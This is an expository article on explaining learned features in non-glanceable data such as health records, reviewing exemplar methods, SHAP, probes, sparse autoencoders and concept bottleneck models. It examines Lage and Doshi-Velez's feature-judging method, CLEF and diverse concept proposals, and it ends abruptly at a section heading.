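# Explaining learned features in health records and other data that cannot be read at a glance

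## Why a learned feature is harder to show in a health record than in an image

A machine-learning model starts from raw features. In a photograph these are pixel values; in a health record they are columns, such as a laboratory value or the number of times a diagnosis code appears. From them most modern models compute further quantities of their own, which researchers call learned features (also latents, or dimensions of the representation). In the simplest case a learned feature *h* is a weighted sum,

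*h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where the *x*'s are the raw features and training sets the weights *w*. A neural network stacks many such sums, with a nonlinear step between one layer and the next.

Training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It does not force *h* to match a concept, which is a unit of meaning that people already use, such as "anxiety" or "kidney failure". Sometimes *h* matches a concept closely, and sometimes it mixes two concepts or follows something nobody has a word for. Anyone who wants to check or correct the model has to find out what its learned features stand for, and researchers developed many of the usual methods for this using images.

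### How people make sense of a feature learned from images

The most common way to explain a learned feature is to show exemplars. An instance is one item of the data, such as an image or a patient's record, and an exemplar is an instance on which the feature is especially strong. Researchers compute the feature for every image in a collection, sort the images by its strength and look at the top ones. In a typical case from *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the top images for feature 3067 of one network share a white throat and black eyes, which the reader can see without any statistics.

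Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much example images help people predict what activates a feature. Participants saw photographs that strongly activate one feature of an image classifier, beside photographs that hardly activate it, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With synthetic images optimised to activate the feature as strongly as possible, they were right 82% of the time. People with no experience of convolutional networks did about as well as experts. The test was easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature's range. The groups were also small (10 people in one experiment, 23 in the other). *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support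 Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a harder task, about what causes a feature to activate. People were right about 67% of the time with any kind of reference image, only slightly more often than with none.

The other way is to vary the feature, for example by turning it up in an image generator, and compare the new image with the original. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) notes that this technique, known as steering, shows a feature's effects, which need not resemble whatever activates it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that exemplars, the top images for a feature, can look coherent even when the feature has no proven influence on the model's output. So even explanations of image features raise the question of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model computes or merely sounds plausible.

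Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, developed a procedure that relies on looking at images to find features that are both useful and nameable. They used eight categories of outdoor scene and eight kinds of animal, and described each image by a short list of numbers *x* that summarise its layout or colours. Their program checks which categories it still confuses and fits a plane (the points where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0) that divides them into two groups. An image's distance from the plane, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a candidate learned feature.

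To find out whether the candidate means anything to a person, the program takes the line perpendicular to the plane and divides the range that holds 95% of the training images into 15 equal steps. From each step, it picks the three images closest to the median in every other direction. Ideally, the resulting collage of 45 images shows one property changing from left to right while the others stay the same. An annotator names that property or rejects the candidate.

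Parikh and Grauman asked 20 online workers to name the property shown in each collage and rate it from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). A property counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. The names included "congested", "green" and "spotted". About 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word for the 50 most obvious candidates, compared with about six for the 50 subtlest. One plane separated elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep from gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas. It was useful to the classifier, but the workers found it unnameable. To reduce the time needed from workers, a second model learned from the nameable planes to predict which new ones people could name, and it beat chance in all four combinations of dataset and image description. Parikh and Grauman collected the workers' answers beforehand and replayed them to the program instead of asking workers while it ran.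 The classifier was somewhat less accurate when restricted to named features than when it used every plane it found.

### Glanceable data

The arithmetic of that procedure would also work on health records. One could fit a plane through patients' records, divide the perpendicular into 15 steps and pick the three most typical patients at each. The difficulty comes at the last step, when a person looks at the result. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) note in passing that Parikh and Grauman's method works well with images, but "it is not clear how this would work with data ..." [sic]. Their own method asks users about the columns of the data instead of individual patients.

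Lage and Doshi-Velez applied the word "glanceable" to data. In their sense, data are glanceable if a person can take in and compare single instances within seconds, as with most photographs. Interface designers had already used the word for well over a decade to describe displays designed to be read quickly. Matthews (2006), in *Designing and evaluating glanceable peripheral displays*, applied it to screens at the edge of a person's attention, which were meant to let people keep up with several tasks without breaking off the main one. The length of a glance varies by field. *Characterizing Glanceable Visualizations* (Blascheck, Bentley and colleagues, 2021) reports 50 to 500 milliseconds in vision science, up to two seconds in research on charts, and up to five seconds in research on devices built into everyday surroundings.

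People grasp the general meaning of a scene within 100 milliseconds, according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, and *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes* cites experiments in which viewers told natural from man-made scenes after 16 milliseconds. Blascheck and colleagues explain that people perceive colour, length and curvature across the whole field of view at once, but have to check items one by one to find some combinations, such as an orange circle among orange squares and blue circles. Text is poorly suited to glancing. *Web pages*, a study of what people see in a single fixation, notes that people may have to read it.

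People take in images quickly, so someone trying to interpret a learned feature can compare dozens of instances in a minute. They see the visible properties together and don't have to decide in advance whether to check the posture, the colour or the background. They can also spot causes that should be irrelevant. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes Samoyed dogs for wolves because of the snow behind them. Anyone looking at the photographs sees the snow, even if they are only trying to examine the dogs.

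### What a health record contains

A health record mixes codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures with laboratory values and written notes. The diagnosis codes alone come from a vocabulary of over 10,000, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, a workshop version of Lage and Doshi-Velez's work. Laboratory values can be in different units, so a blood glucose of 5.4 mmol/L in one hospital is the same result as 97 mg/dL in another. Every entry has a time, and a gap between entries may mean that the patient was well or that another hospital treated them.

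For machine learning, researchers often reduce a health record to counts. The psychiatric dataset in the workshop paper has 9,802 patients and 989 columns, each holding the number of times a diagnosis, prescription or procedure occurs in the patient's past. This discards the order and timing of events, so five prescriptions for lorazepam, a sedative, look the same whether they fell within one month or across ten years.

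In an invented example on that scale, two patients, A and B, both score 6 on a learned feature that is 0 for most patients.

| | Glucose tests | Hyperlipidemia | Type II diabetes | Lorazepam | Alprazolam | Generalized anxiety | Anxiety, unspecified | Insomnia | 981 other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | mostly 0 |
| Patient B | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | mostly 0 |

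The feature is the sum of the table's lorazepam, alprazolam, generalized anxiety and unspecified anxiety columns, which is 5 + 1 for patient A and 4 + 2 for patient B. The patients have the same condition, but their doctors prescribed different drugs and recorded it under different codes, so none of these four columns is non-zero for both patients. A reader would reasonably guess that the feature has to do with diabetes, because the two rows nearly agree on the left of the table. A psychiatrist might work out the feature from these eight columns, but with all 989 she would have to know where to look. A collage of 45 patients in the manner of Parikh and Grauman would contain 44,505 numbers.

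Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, describe the same difficulty for tables in general. The visual system compresses a million pixels into one recognisable thing, while a row of 500 columns has to pass through working memory one variable at a time, and working memory holds about seven items. They argue for examples that show parts of rows, meaning a handful of columns that belong together and correspond to something a person recognises. In the invented example, cutting the table down to the two drugs and the two anxiety codes would make the common cause plain. But a person or an algorithm first has to pick those four columns out of 989, and Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that nobody has yet managed to extract such parts successfully from tabular data. Their position paper reports no new user experiment.

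### What it takes to read a chart

One might answer that clinicians read records for a living and could simply read the exemplars. They could, slowly. Chart review means going through a patient's record to establish some fact about the patient, and Lage and Doshi-Velez call it "much more time-consuming than labeling an image". Several studies put numbers on it:

- *A Semiautomated Chart Review for Assessing the Development of Radiation Pneumonitis* reports an average of 30 minutes per patient, for charts of 28 documents on average.
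- *Performance of a rule-based semi-automated method to optimize chart abstraction*, on lung cancer patients, has a median of 21.5 minutes.
- The research nurses in *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time* read every chart in full and needed about 45 minutes for each. Their agreement with one another ranged from perfect to no better than chance, depending on the condition.

Oncology charts can run to hundreds of pages. *Approach to machine learning for extraction of real-world data variables* mentions that one company, Flatiron Health, has a workforce of thousands to extract data from them.

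At 30 minutes a chart, one collage of 45 patients would take a reader 22.5 hours, and Parikh and Grauman had 20 readers per collage and 247 possible candidates for each dataset and image description. The comparison is rough, since these reviewers read written notes, not rows of counts. It also understates the difficulty of reading records in one respect, because the reviewers knew what they were looking for. In the lung cancer study, a keyword search cut the median time to 6.9 minutes because the researchers could name the type of scan they wanted, whereas a person looking at the exemplars of an unnamed feature has no keyword to search for.

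*User-Centered Clinical Display Design Issues for Inpatient Providers* is an ethnographic study of 13 hospital physicians and other providers, ten of them anesthesia staff, at one American medical centre. They usually opened a record to assemble a clinical picture around a particular question, under time pressure and with incomplete information. They picked out the relevant information, which varied with the question and with the reader's specialty. They worried about what was missing, and they weighed each entry by its source. They trusted laboratory results, found billing codes "rather suspect", and placed other doctors' notes somewhere in between. When a diagnosis, a drug and a test result agreed, they had more confidence than any single entry could give them.

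A row of counts keeps the codes but omits much of what these clinicians relied on, including the dates, the notes and who made each entry. *Prospects for AI clinical summarization* likewise describes diagnosis codes as often full of errors, and says that most of a record's value is in the free text, especially for chronic conditions.

The providers in the ethnographic study preferred quick recognition and searched when that failed. When they had very little time, they did a "chart biopsy", their term for reading one valuable part of the chart, such as the last discharge summary, and skipping the rest. So clinicians do glance at records where the display allows it, and the difference between images and tables is less sharp than the contrast so far suggests. When a single laboratory value is plotted over time, the exact figures disappear but the trend is visible at once. The study also included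 a single picture of ten years of one patient's record, with a band for each organ system showing how much data there was and when. The participants liked it, and one recalled recognising a child's congenital heart disease from a similar display "just by looking at it", though nobody has tested the design rigorously.

Training also changes what a person can read at a glance. A cardiologist can read an electrocardiogram that most people see only as a wavy line. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that radiologists can tell abnormal from normal medical images better than chance after 250 to 500 milliseconds. A lay person sees only that the picture is a mammogram. However, neither plotting the data nor training the reader solves the problem for learned features. A plot works because it shows one or a few quantities that somebody chose, but a learned feature may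 draw on hundreds of columns, and we don't know what to plot.

### Other tools for getting at a learned feature

Researchers have tools that do not depend on looking at whole instances, and the anxiety example is enough to define the main ones.

**Attribution** scores how much each raw feature contributed to one prediction. In SHAP, the best-known method, these scores and a baseline sum to the prediction. SHAP scores a column by averaging how much the output changes when that column is revealed to the model, across the possible orders of revealing the columns. Researchers can apply the same calculation to a learned feature. Relative to a patient with none of the four codes, patient A's score of 6 splits into 5 for lorazepam and 1 for generalized anxiety, and patient B's into 4 for alprazolam and 2 for unspecified anxiety. Both lists are correct, and each reduces 989 columns to two, but they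 have no entries in common, so the reader has to infer that both concern anxiety.

A **linear probe** starts from the word. Somebody labels a set of patients as anxious or not, and a simple linear model learns to predict the label from the network's internal values *a*:

probability of anxiety = σ(*v*·*a* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new patients, the internal values carry information about anxiety. Whether the network uses that information for its own prediction is a separate question. Geometrically a probe is a dividing plane like Parikh and Grauman's; they had the plane and wanted a name, whereas here the name comes first.

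A **concept bottleneck model** has concepts built into its design. It computes *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the raw features *x* into a small set of concepts (anxiety: yes, insomnia: no) and *f* makes the prediction *ŷ* from those concepts alone. A doctor who knows that the patient is not anxious can change that one value and see how the prediction changes. In the original design, which Lage and Doshi-Velez credit to Koh and colleagues (2020), the training data must include concept labels. An annotator can label an image by looking at it, but may have to review a patient's chart to label a health record.

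A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It rewrites a network's internal values as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and in a common version it does so as follows:

1. Encode: multiply the internal values *a* by a matrix to get one activation for each dictionary feature, with many more features than there were internal values.
2. Keep the *K* largest activations and set the rest to zero. With *K* = 2, the activations (0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 0, 1.8, 0.1) become (0, 3.1, 0, 0, 1.8, 0).
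3. Decode: add up the dictionary entries that remain, here 3.1 times entry 2 plus 1.8 times entry 5, to get an approximation of *a*.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary until the approximation is close. Because only a few features are active for any one instance, each is more likely to stand for a single thing than an ordinary internal value is. But the trained features are numbered, not named. Feature 3067, the one for a white throat and black eyes, came from a sparse autoencoder, and people could tell what it stood for by looking at its top images. The top patients for a feature learned from health records are rows like A and B, which cannot be read at a glance.

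## Asking the user about features instead of patients

A row of 989 counts is hard to read, but every column has a name, and a psychiatrist knows what lorazepam is for without looking at patients. Lage and Doshi-Velez's method relies on this knowledge. The user sees one raw feature and one concept, such as "lorazepam" and "anxiety", and says whether the two belong together.

The question makes sense only because a column of a health record means something on its own. Nobody could say whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 of an image belongs to the concept "wolf". With images the user still has to look at instances, as in the procedure in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021). There, too, the user accepts or rejects, but she judges a neuron by seeing where it responds in a set of sample images. If she recognises something, such as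 a horizontal line or the colour red, the program freezes that neuron and retrains the others. Pan and Zhang used handwritten digits and reported no user study.

### From codes to concepts to a prediction

Lage and Doshi-Velez's model has two stages, both simple enough to follow by hand. The first turns a patient's counts *x* into a few concepts, each either 0 or 1. It uses a table *A*, in which *A*ᵢⱼ = 1 if the user has accepted raw feature *i* for concept *j*:

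*c*ⱼ = 1 if *A*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *A*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … + *A*ₙⱼ*x*ₙ ≥ 1, and otherwise *c*ⱼ = 0.

A patient has the concept if any accepted feature occurs in the record at least once. Clinical researchers already define conditions in much the same way, usually with rules they write by hand. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, the workshop version, quotes a published rule for type 2 diabetes that requires at least one diagnosis code and at least one prescription for a non-insulin drug that lowers blood sugar.

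The second stage is a logistic regression on the concepts alone:

*ŷ* = σ(*W*·*c* + *b*).

This makes the model a concept bottleneck model that needs no concept labels for patients, and each concept is a list that anyone can read. Lage and Doshi-Velez argue that if the lists match what the user means by the concepts, she can understand the model from the weights *W* alone.

The workshop paper includes a model that a practising psychiatrist built with the program. It predicts whether a patient with depression will receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant, and the sum inside σ is

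0.704 × insomnia + 0.589 × anxiety − 0.231 × overweight + *b*.

The anxiety list contains generalized anxiety, unspecified anxiety, lorazepam, clonazepam, and alprazolam. The insomnia list contains "other insomnia" and trazodone. The overweight list contains unspecified obesity, hyperlipidemia, a glucose test, two codes for type II diabetes, and the diabetes drug glyburide.

In the invented example, patient A has lorazepam and generalized anxiety, and patient B has alprazolam and unspecified anxiety, so both now have anxiety = 1. Both also have overweight = 1, but only patient A has an insomnia code. If their other columns hold nothing relevant, patient A's sum is 1.062 + *b* and patient B's is 0.358 + *b*. The whole difference, 0.704, comes from insomnia and doubles the odds of the prescription. A reader can check every step, which was not feasible with the two rows of 989 counts.

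### Choosing the next question

The user starts by giving each concept one raw feature as a seed, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety. Lage and Doshi-Velez expect clinicians to find this easy, and to have trouble only with the many other, rarer codes and drugs. The program then proposes features for one concept at a time, so that the user doesn't have to keep switching between concepts. The program adds only the features she accepts to that concept's list, and refits the weights after each addition.

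The data has 989 columns and the program asks perhaps ten questions per concept, so its choice of questions matters a lot. It ranks the candidates by two scores.

The **predictive score** is the accuracy the model would have with the candidate feature added to the list. To compute it, the program adds the feature provisionally, keeps the weights fixed and counts the correct predictions. This took about two seconds per proposal on the restaurant reviews described below. Speed matters for a live system because, in an earlier study cited by Lage and Doshi-Velez, people could not complete their task when updates took more than ten seconds.

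The **acceptance score** estimates how likely the user is to say yes, on the assumption that she will treat similar features alike. Two features count as similar if they tend to occur in the same patients. The measure is the Jaccard similarity *J*, which in its simplest form is the number of patients with both codes divided by the number with at least one. If 60 patients have clonazepam or lorazepam in their records and 15 of them have both, *J* = 0.25. For a candidate *m*, the workshop paper gives the probability of an answer *u* (1 for yes, 0 for no) as

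P(*u*) = (1/*Z*) exp(−½ Σ *J*(*m*, *m*′)(*u* − *u*ₘ′)²),

where the sum runs over the features *m*′ that the user has already judged for this concept, and *u*ₘ′ is her answer to each. A term vanishes whenever the two answers agree. So if *S*₊ is the candidate's total similarity to the accepted features and *S*₋ its total similarity to the rejected ones, and *Z* makes the two probabilities add up to 1, the formula reduces to

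P(yes) = σ(½(*S*₊ − *S*₋)).

A candidate that resembles nothing judged so far gets 0.5. One with *S*₊ = 0.8 and *S*₋ = 0.2 gets 0.57.

To combine the scores, the program keeps the 5% of candidates with the highest predictive scores (about 49 of 989) and proposes the one with the highest acceptance score.

Each score has a weakness when used alone. Suppose most doctors prescribe a patient lorazepam or alprazolam but seldom both, as with patients A and B. The two drugs then rarely appear in the same record, so their Jaccard similarity is close to zero and the acceptance score doesn't show that they belong together. The predictive score can still find alprazolam, but it will just as readily propose codes from a different concept that affects the outcome in the same direction. Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial dataset with both problems. After four proposals per concept, the combined method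 labelled 99.4% of concepts correctly, compared with 97.8% for the predictive score alone and 89.2% for the acceptance score alone.

The choice mattered less on real records. In the workshop paper's psychiatric experiment, all three versions ended up with a concept accuracy of about 0.81. The combined method got more features accepted than the predictive score alone, ending with 27 on the lists against 14. This is a modest benefit, since a user who has to reject nearly every suggested feature may lose patience.

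### How the anxiety list grew

The psychiatrist in the workshop paper started the list for anxiety with "generalized anxiety" and then responded to ten proposed features. After accepting clonazepam, the psychiatrist was offered lorazepam, another benzodiazepine. Both went onto the list, along with alprazolam and the code for unspecified anxiety. "Group psychotherapy" clearly goes along with anxiety, but the psychiatrist was unsure whether it was "close enough".

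Lage and Doshi-Velez give the code "other insomnia" as an example of a feature that the user should reject when it is proposed for the anxiety concept. Adding it might well make the concept better at predicting psychiatric outcomes, since insomnia has the largest weight of the three concepts in the psychiatrist's model. But a doctor who read "anxiety = 1" for a patient who only sleeps badly would be misled, so the program gives up the accuracy. Insomnia was a separate concept in the interview, so the code still had a place in the model, and the tool let the psychiatrist move a proposed feature to another concept.

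The workshop paper shows how much this kind of rejection can lower prediction accuracy, a tradeoff that is by design. It compares a simulated user who rejects whatever does not belong with one who accepts every proposal. On the psychiatric records, accepting everything raised prediction accuracy from 0.604 to 0.648 and cut concept accuracy from 0.811 to 0.634. On the restaurant reviews, it raised prediction accuracy from 0.756 to 0.854 and cut concept accuracy from 0.806 to 0.759.

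### Results on psychiatric records and restaurant reviews

The main experiments in Lage and Doshi-Velez used the psychiatric dataset, which has 9,802 patients and 989 columns. The patients came from two New England hospitals and all had a diagnosis of depression. The counts covered the two years before each patient's first antidepressant. The second dataset had 7,496 Yelp restaurants and 1,228 columns of word counts, and the task was to tell restaurants with four or more stars from those with two or fewer. In both datasets the two outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

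The psychiatric concepts were anxiety, addiction, being female, and a hospital stay or emergency department visit. Lage and Doshi-Velez deleted the recorded gender, so the program had to reconstruct it from codes such as those for pregnancy. The Yelp concepts were mention of service, positive ambiance and positive food texture. The first author listed the raw features that belong to each concept, after discussing the medical ones with a psychiatrist. A script simulating the user then accepted a proposal if it was on the list. Each run allowed ten proposals per concept, and the experiment covered 25 randomly drawn sets of seeds.

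Two rival methods got the same number of answers from the simulated user. In one, the user labelled instances, for example by saying whether a given patient has anxiety, and a sparse logistic regression learned each concept from the labels. The other was an anchored topic model, which looks for groups of features that occur together. The user steers it by approving "anchors", features that belong to only one group. Three other models made predictions without concepts.

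| | Concept accuracy, psychiatric | Prediction accuracy, psychiatric | Concept accuracy, Yelp | Prediction accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging features | 0.778 | 0.606 | 0.707 | 0.780 |
| Anchored topic model | 0.648 | 0.611 | 0.596 | 0.811 |
| Labelling instances | 0.598 | 0.581 | 0.612 | 0.753 |
| Sparse logistic regression on raw features | – | 0.588 | – | 0.696 |
| Neural network | – | 0.635 | – | 0.909 |
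| Random forest | – | 0.670 | – | 0.935 |

Asking users to judge features produced by far the most accurate concepts in both datasets. On the psychiatric records, the method predicted about as well as the topic model and clearly worse than the random forest. Its improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5, was about three fifths of the random forest's. On Yelp, the topic model predicted better than the method, scoring 0.811 against 0.780, and Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest that this is because topic models suit text. But the topics were muddled, and the strongest words for food texture included "vegas" as well as "creamy".

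The comparison of concept accuracy is biased towards the new method, though this is not visible in the numbers. The true concepts in this experiment were lists of features, which is the form the method learns, while its rivals had to approximate them with weighted sums or topics. The simulated user also never added a feature to a list where it did not belong, so the method could miss patients who had a concept but could not include patients who lacked it.

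A concept built this way could miss a great deal. In the Yelp run with the highest concept accuracy, the concept "mention of service" ended up with only its seed word, "reservation", although the hand-made list had more than 20 words, including "waiter" and "manager". After choosing the seed, the user can only accept or reject the words the program proposes, and the program looks for words that improve the prediction. Lage and Doshi-Velez count a concept as intuitive if the user has accepted every feature in it, so "reservation" alone qualifies, although hardly anybody would call it a definition of service.

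Lage and Doshi-Velez also tested whether the program saves work compared with writing the lists by hand, which they simulated by drawing features at random from the hand-made lists. On the psychiatric data, some concepts needed about 50 random features to match the accuracy that the program reached with ten proposals, and on Yelp random features never matched it. This result is fragile. In the workshop paper, which used seven psychiatric concepts and let the program learn how many codes a patient needs to have a concept, four features per concept were enough on the psychiatric data and five on Yelp. Random selection is also a poor imitation of a clinician, who would presumably start with the common codes because they cover the most patients.

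### The simulated user and the psychiatrist

All of these figures depend on the user knowing the right answer to every question. They show that the procedure is efficient if people judge features well, but not whether people do. Lage and Doshi-Velez say that they did not test the method extensively with users.

Even the hand-made lists appear to contain mistakes. The 70 codes for being female include 721.0, the ICD-9 code for cervical spondylosis, or wear in the joints of the neck, probably because "cervical" can also refer to the cervix. One such entry makes little difference to a benchmark, but under the rule that any accepted feature is enough, every patient with this code would be classified as female.

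Lage and Doshi-Velez also worry that a user might sincerely accept a feature that makes the concept less like what she has in mind. This seems to have happened with the psychiatrist's overweight list in the workshop paper, which started from "obesity, unspecified". The psychiatrist hesitated over type II diabetes, but both diabetes codes ended up on the list, as did the glucose test and glyburide. Four of the six entries concern diabetes, and only the starting entry concerns weight. Each addition was defensible, since obesity and diabetes often occur together, but each also made similar features more likely to come up next. The invented patients A and B both counted as overweight above, though neither has an obesity code.

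The interview was otherwise encouraging. The psychiatrist, who had evaluated machine-learning models before, worked through three concepts over Zoom and found most decisions "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". Some proposals were clearly irrelevant, such as "other dyschromia", a skin discolouration, for insomnia, but the psychiatrist had expected the program to explore and did not mind. However, only one psychiatrist was interviewed, and nobody compared the answers with a second psychiatrist's or with the patients' charts. The interview appears to be the only published test of the procedure with a real user.

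### How well people judge features

Better evidence comes from text, where researchers had been asking people about single words for years. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (2006), Raghavan, Madani and Jones had people sort documents into categories, such as baseball and hockey, and also judge whether particular words or phrases would help tell the categories apart. Sorting a document took 14.3 seconds on average and judging a word took 2.8 seconds, so people could judge about five words in the time it took to sort one document.

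Raghavan and colleagues checked the answers against the 20 most informative words in the full labelled collection. People found 65% of those words, and 58% of the words they marked were among the 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%. So people knew things about the words that the classifier would have needed many more examples to learn. They also agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

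Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, found an even larger advantage. They asked people to match words to categories, such as "puck" to hockey. On the task of telling posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, a classifier reached 80% accuracy after one minute of labelling words, compared with 77% after ten minutes of labelling documents. Later tools used both kinds of label. Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, presented one that learns from them quickly enough for a live session.

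Asking about features should save even more time with health records, because a chart takes much longer to read than a news article. Forty questions, the number in the psychiatric experiment, would take two minutes at the speed of Raghavan and colleagues' participants, while reading forty charts at 30 minutes each would take 20 hours. Codes probably take longer to judge than everyday words, but even if each code took ten times as long, the questions would take only 20 minutes.

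Accuracy is less certain to carry over. The simulated user made no mistakes, while Raghavan and colleagues' participants missed a third of the important words and marked many unimportant ones. Some errors came from a lack of knowledge. When judging words for articles about company earnings, one participant passed over "ct" and realised that it stood for "cents" only when she read the articles. People who knew little about a subject found the words very hard to judge, and overall, participants rated words slightly harder than documents (3.8 against 4.2 on a scale where 5 is very easy). Psychiatrists know their codes better than these participants knew their topics, so they may well do better. But a code, like "ct", can be ambiguous without its context. Lorazepam, for instance, is also used to treat seizures.

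The two methods also differ in how much harm a user's mistake does. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the count of each marked word by 10 and left the others unchanged, so the classifier could still learn from a word the user overlooked. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's model, the concept cannot use a feature that the user wrongly rejects, and if she wrongly accepts a common code, the model assigns the concept to every patient with that code. Lage and Doshi-Velez did not simulate a user who makes errors at a realistic rate, which would have been an easy way to find out how much this matters.

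Raghavan and colleagues also asked a different question, whether a word helps to predict the category, whereas Lage and Doshi-Velez ask whether a code belongs to a concept. A sensible user would say that "other insomnia" helps to predict anxiety but doesn't belong to that concept. That people can spot predictive words is some reason to think they can judge membership, but Raghavan and colleagues didn't test whether they can.

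### Explaining predictions of the risk of death

Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, took over the procedure and put it to a different use. Lage and Doshi-Velez build a transparent model to replace an opaque one. Elshawi and Al-Mallah keep the opaque model, a random forest, and explain its predictions one patient at a time. Their method, CLEF, works as follows:

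1. Draw 1,000 patients from the training data and give more weight to those who resemble the patient in question.
2. Record what the random forest predicts for each of them.
3. Build the concepts by proposing features, as before, but score each candidate by how well the simple model then reproduces the random forest's predictions. The true outcomes play no part.
4. Fit a logistic regression or a small decision tree to the concepts.
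5. Look for the smallest change in the concepts that would reverse the prediction.

In step 3, CLEF also drops the 5% cut-off and picks from the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. Step 5 gives the doctor an explanation that the original method lacked. In one example, the tree attributes a patient's high risk of death to hypertension, obesity and dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats), and it would have predicted a low risk without the dyslipidemia.

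The data came from 34,212 people who took a treadmill stress test at hospitals in the Detroit area. Of these people, 11.5% died within ten years. With seven proposals for each of five concepts, concept accuracy was 98%, compared with 85% for labelling instances. With the random forest's predictions as the labels, the simple model was right 87% or 88% of the time, depending on its form, compared with 77% for labelling instances.

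These figures are much higher than those for the psychiatric patients, but the task was much easier. The records had 43 attributes instead of 989, and many of them were already concepts. The list for "hypertension" begins with the attribute "hypertension = yes" and has seven entries, the same as the number of proposals. The list for "fitness" has two. The program had no long tail of codes to uncover, and a doctor could read most of these columns directly.

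Before the experiment, clinicians defined the concepts, and Al-Mallah, who works at a heart centre in Houston, compiled the lists. Clinicians did not help run the experiment. A simulated user consulted the lists instead, as in the original study.

Elshawi and Al-Mallah ran one study with real people, on a different question. They altered the data so that diabetes appeared to lower the risk of death, trained one model on the altered data and another on the original, and asked 30 postgraduate students to find the bias. The students saw charts of either five concepts or nine raw features. Of the 25 who gave valid responses, all found the bias with the concepts and 80% with the raw features. This is mild evidence that finished concepts are easier to read than raw features. However, the students had only basic medical knowledge, and none had to accept or reject a feature, so the study did not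 test whether a user can build good concepts this way.

Elshawi and Al-Mallah note that in some fields users will struggle to name the concepts, and the procedure cannot start without them. Even where users can name concepts, they may miss one that matters for the outcome. The model then has to predict without it, which limits accuracy however well users judge the features of the other concepts. Lage and Doshi-Velez expect the largest improvement in prediction to come from concepts that the user did not start with but would recognise if shown them. Something other than the user, such as a statistical model or a language model, would have to propose these concepts as well as their features.

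## Letting an expert choose among several learned sets of concepts

A concept bottleneck model can learn its concepts and weights together from the outcomes alone, without a user's list of concepts. But the outcomes rarely determine which concepts it learns, because very different sets can predict them equally well.

For example, suppose a patient with neither anxiety nor insomnia has odds of 1 to 8 of getting some prescription, and each condition multiplies those odds by 4. One model uses the concepts "anxiety" and "insomnia", while another uses "at least one of the two" and "both", with the same weights.

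| Patient has | Anxiety | Insomnia | At least one | Both | Odds in either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 8 |
| Anxiety only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Insomnia only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Anxiety and insomnia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

The two models make the same prediction for every patient, so outcome data cannot be used to choose between them. A psychiatrist would recognise the first pair of concepts at once but would have to work out what the second pair means. Real records allow even more such alternatives, because many columns are correlated and a second model only has to be about as accurate as the first.

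Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, suggest collecting several sets of concepts that predict well and letting an expert choose among them. Unlike a user who accepts or rejects single codes, the expert doesn't have to name any concepts beforehand.

### How the search finds different sets

The method has three steps:

1. Draw a large number of complete models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves through the possible weights and spends most of its time where they fit the data well.
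2. Discard every model whose accuracy falls below a chosen level.
3. Pick *M* models that differ from one another. Start with a random one, then keep adding the model that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already picked.

One of the distances that Brown and colleagues tried rounds every concept to 0 or 1 and counts the values on which two models disagree. Suppose the program has already picked models A and B. A candidate that disagrees with A on 400 values but with B on only 30 scores 30, because it is nearly a copy of B. A candidate that disagrees with each of them on 150 values scores 150, so the program picks it instead.

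As written, the distance compares the first concept of one model with the first concept of the other, so "anxiety, insomnia" and "insomnia, anxiety" count as different sets. Duplicates may therefore fill some of the *M* places.

The expert picks the proposed set that makes the most sense to her. The program can also offer concepts one at a time. If she recognises only one, it keeps that concept fixed, samples the others again and proposes concepts that go with it. She can continue until she is satisfied with the meaning and the accuracy.

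Brown and colleagues don't say how to display the proposals. In their tests each concept is a logistic regression on the raw features, so the expert would presumably read a list of weights. That is easy with five vital signs, but the psychiatric dataset has 989 columns, so 20 sets of three concepts would have 59,340 weights. Somebody would have to shorten the lists before the expert could choose a set.

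### Two tests with known answers

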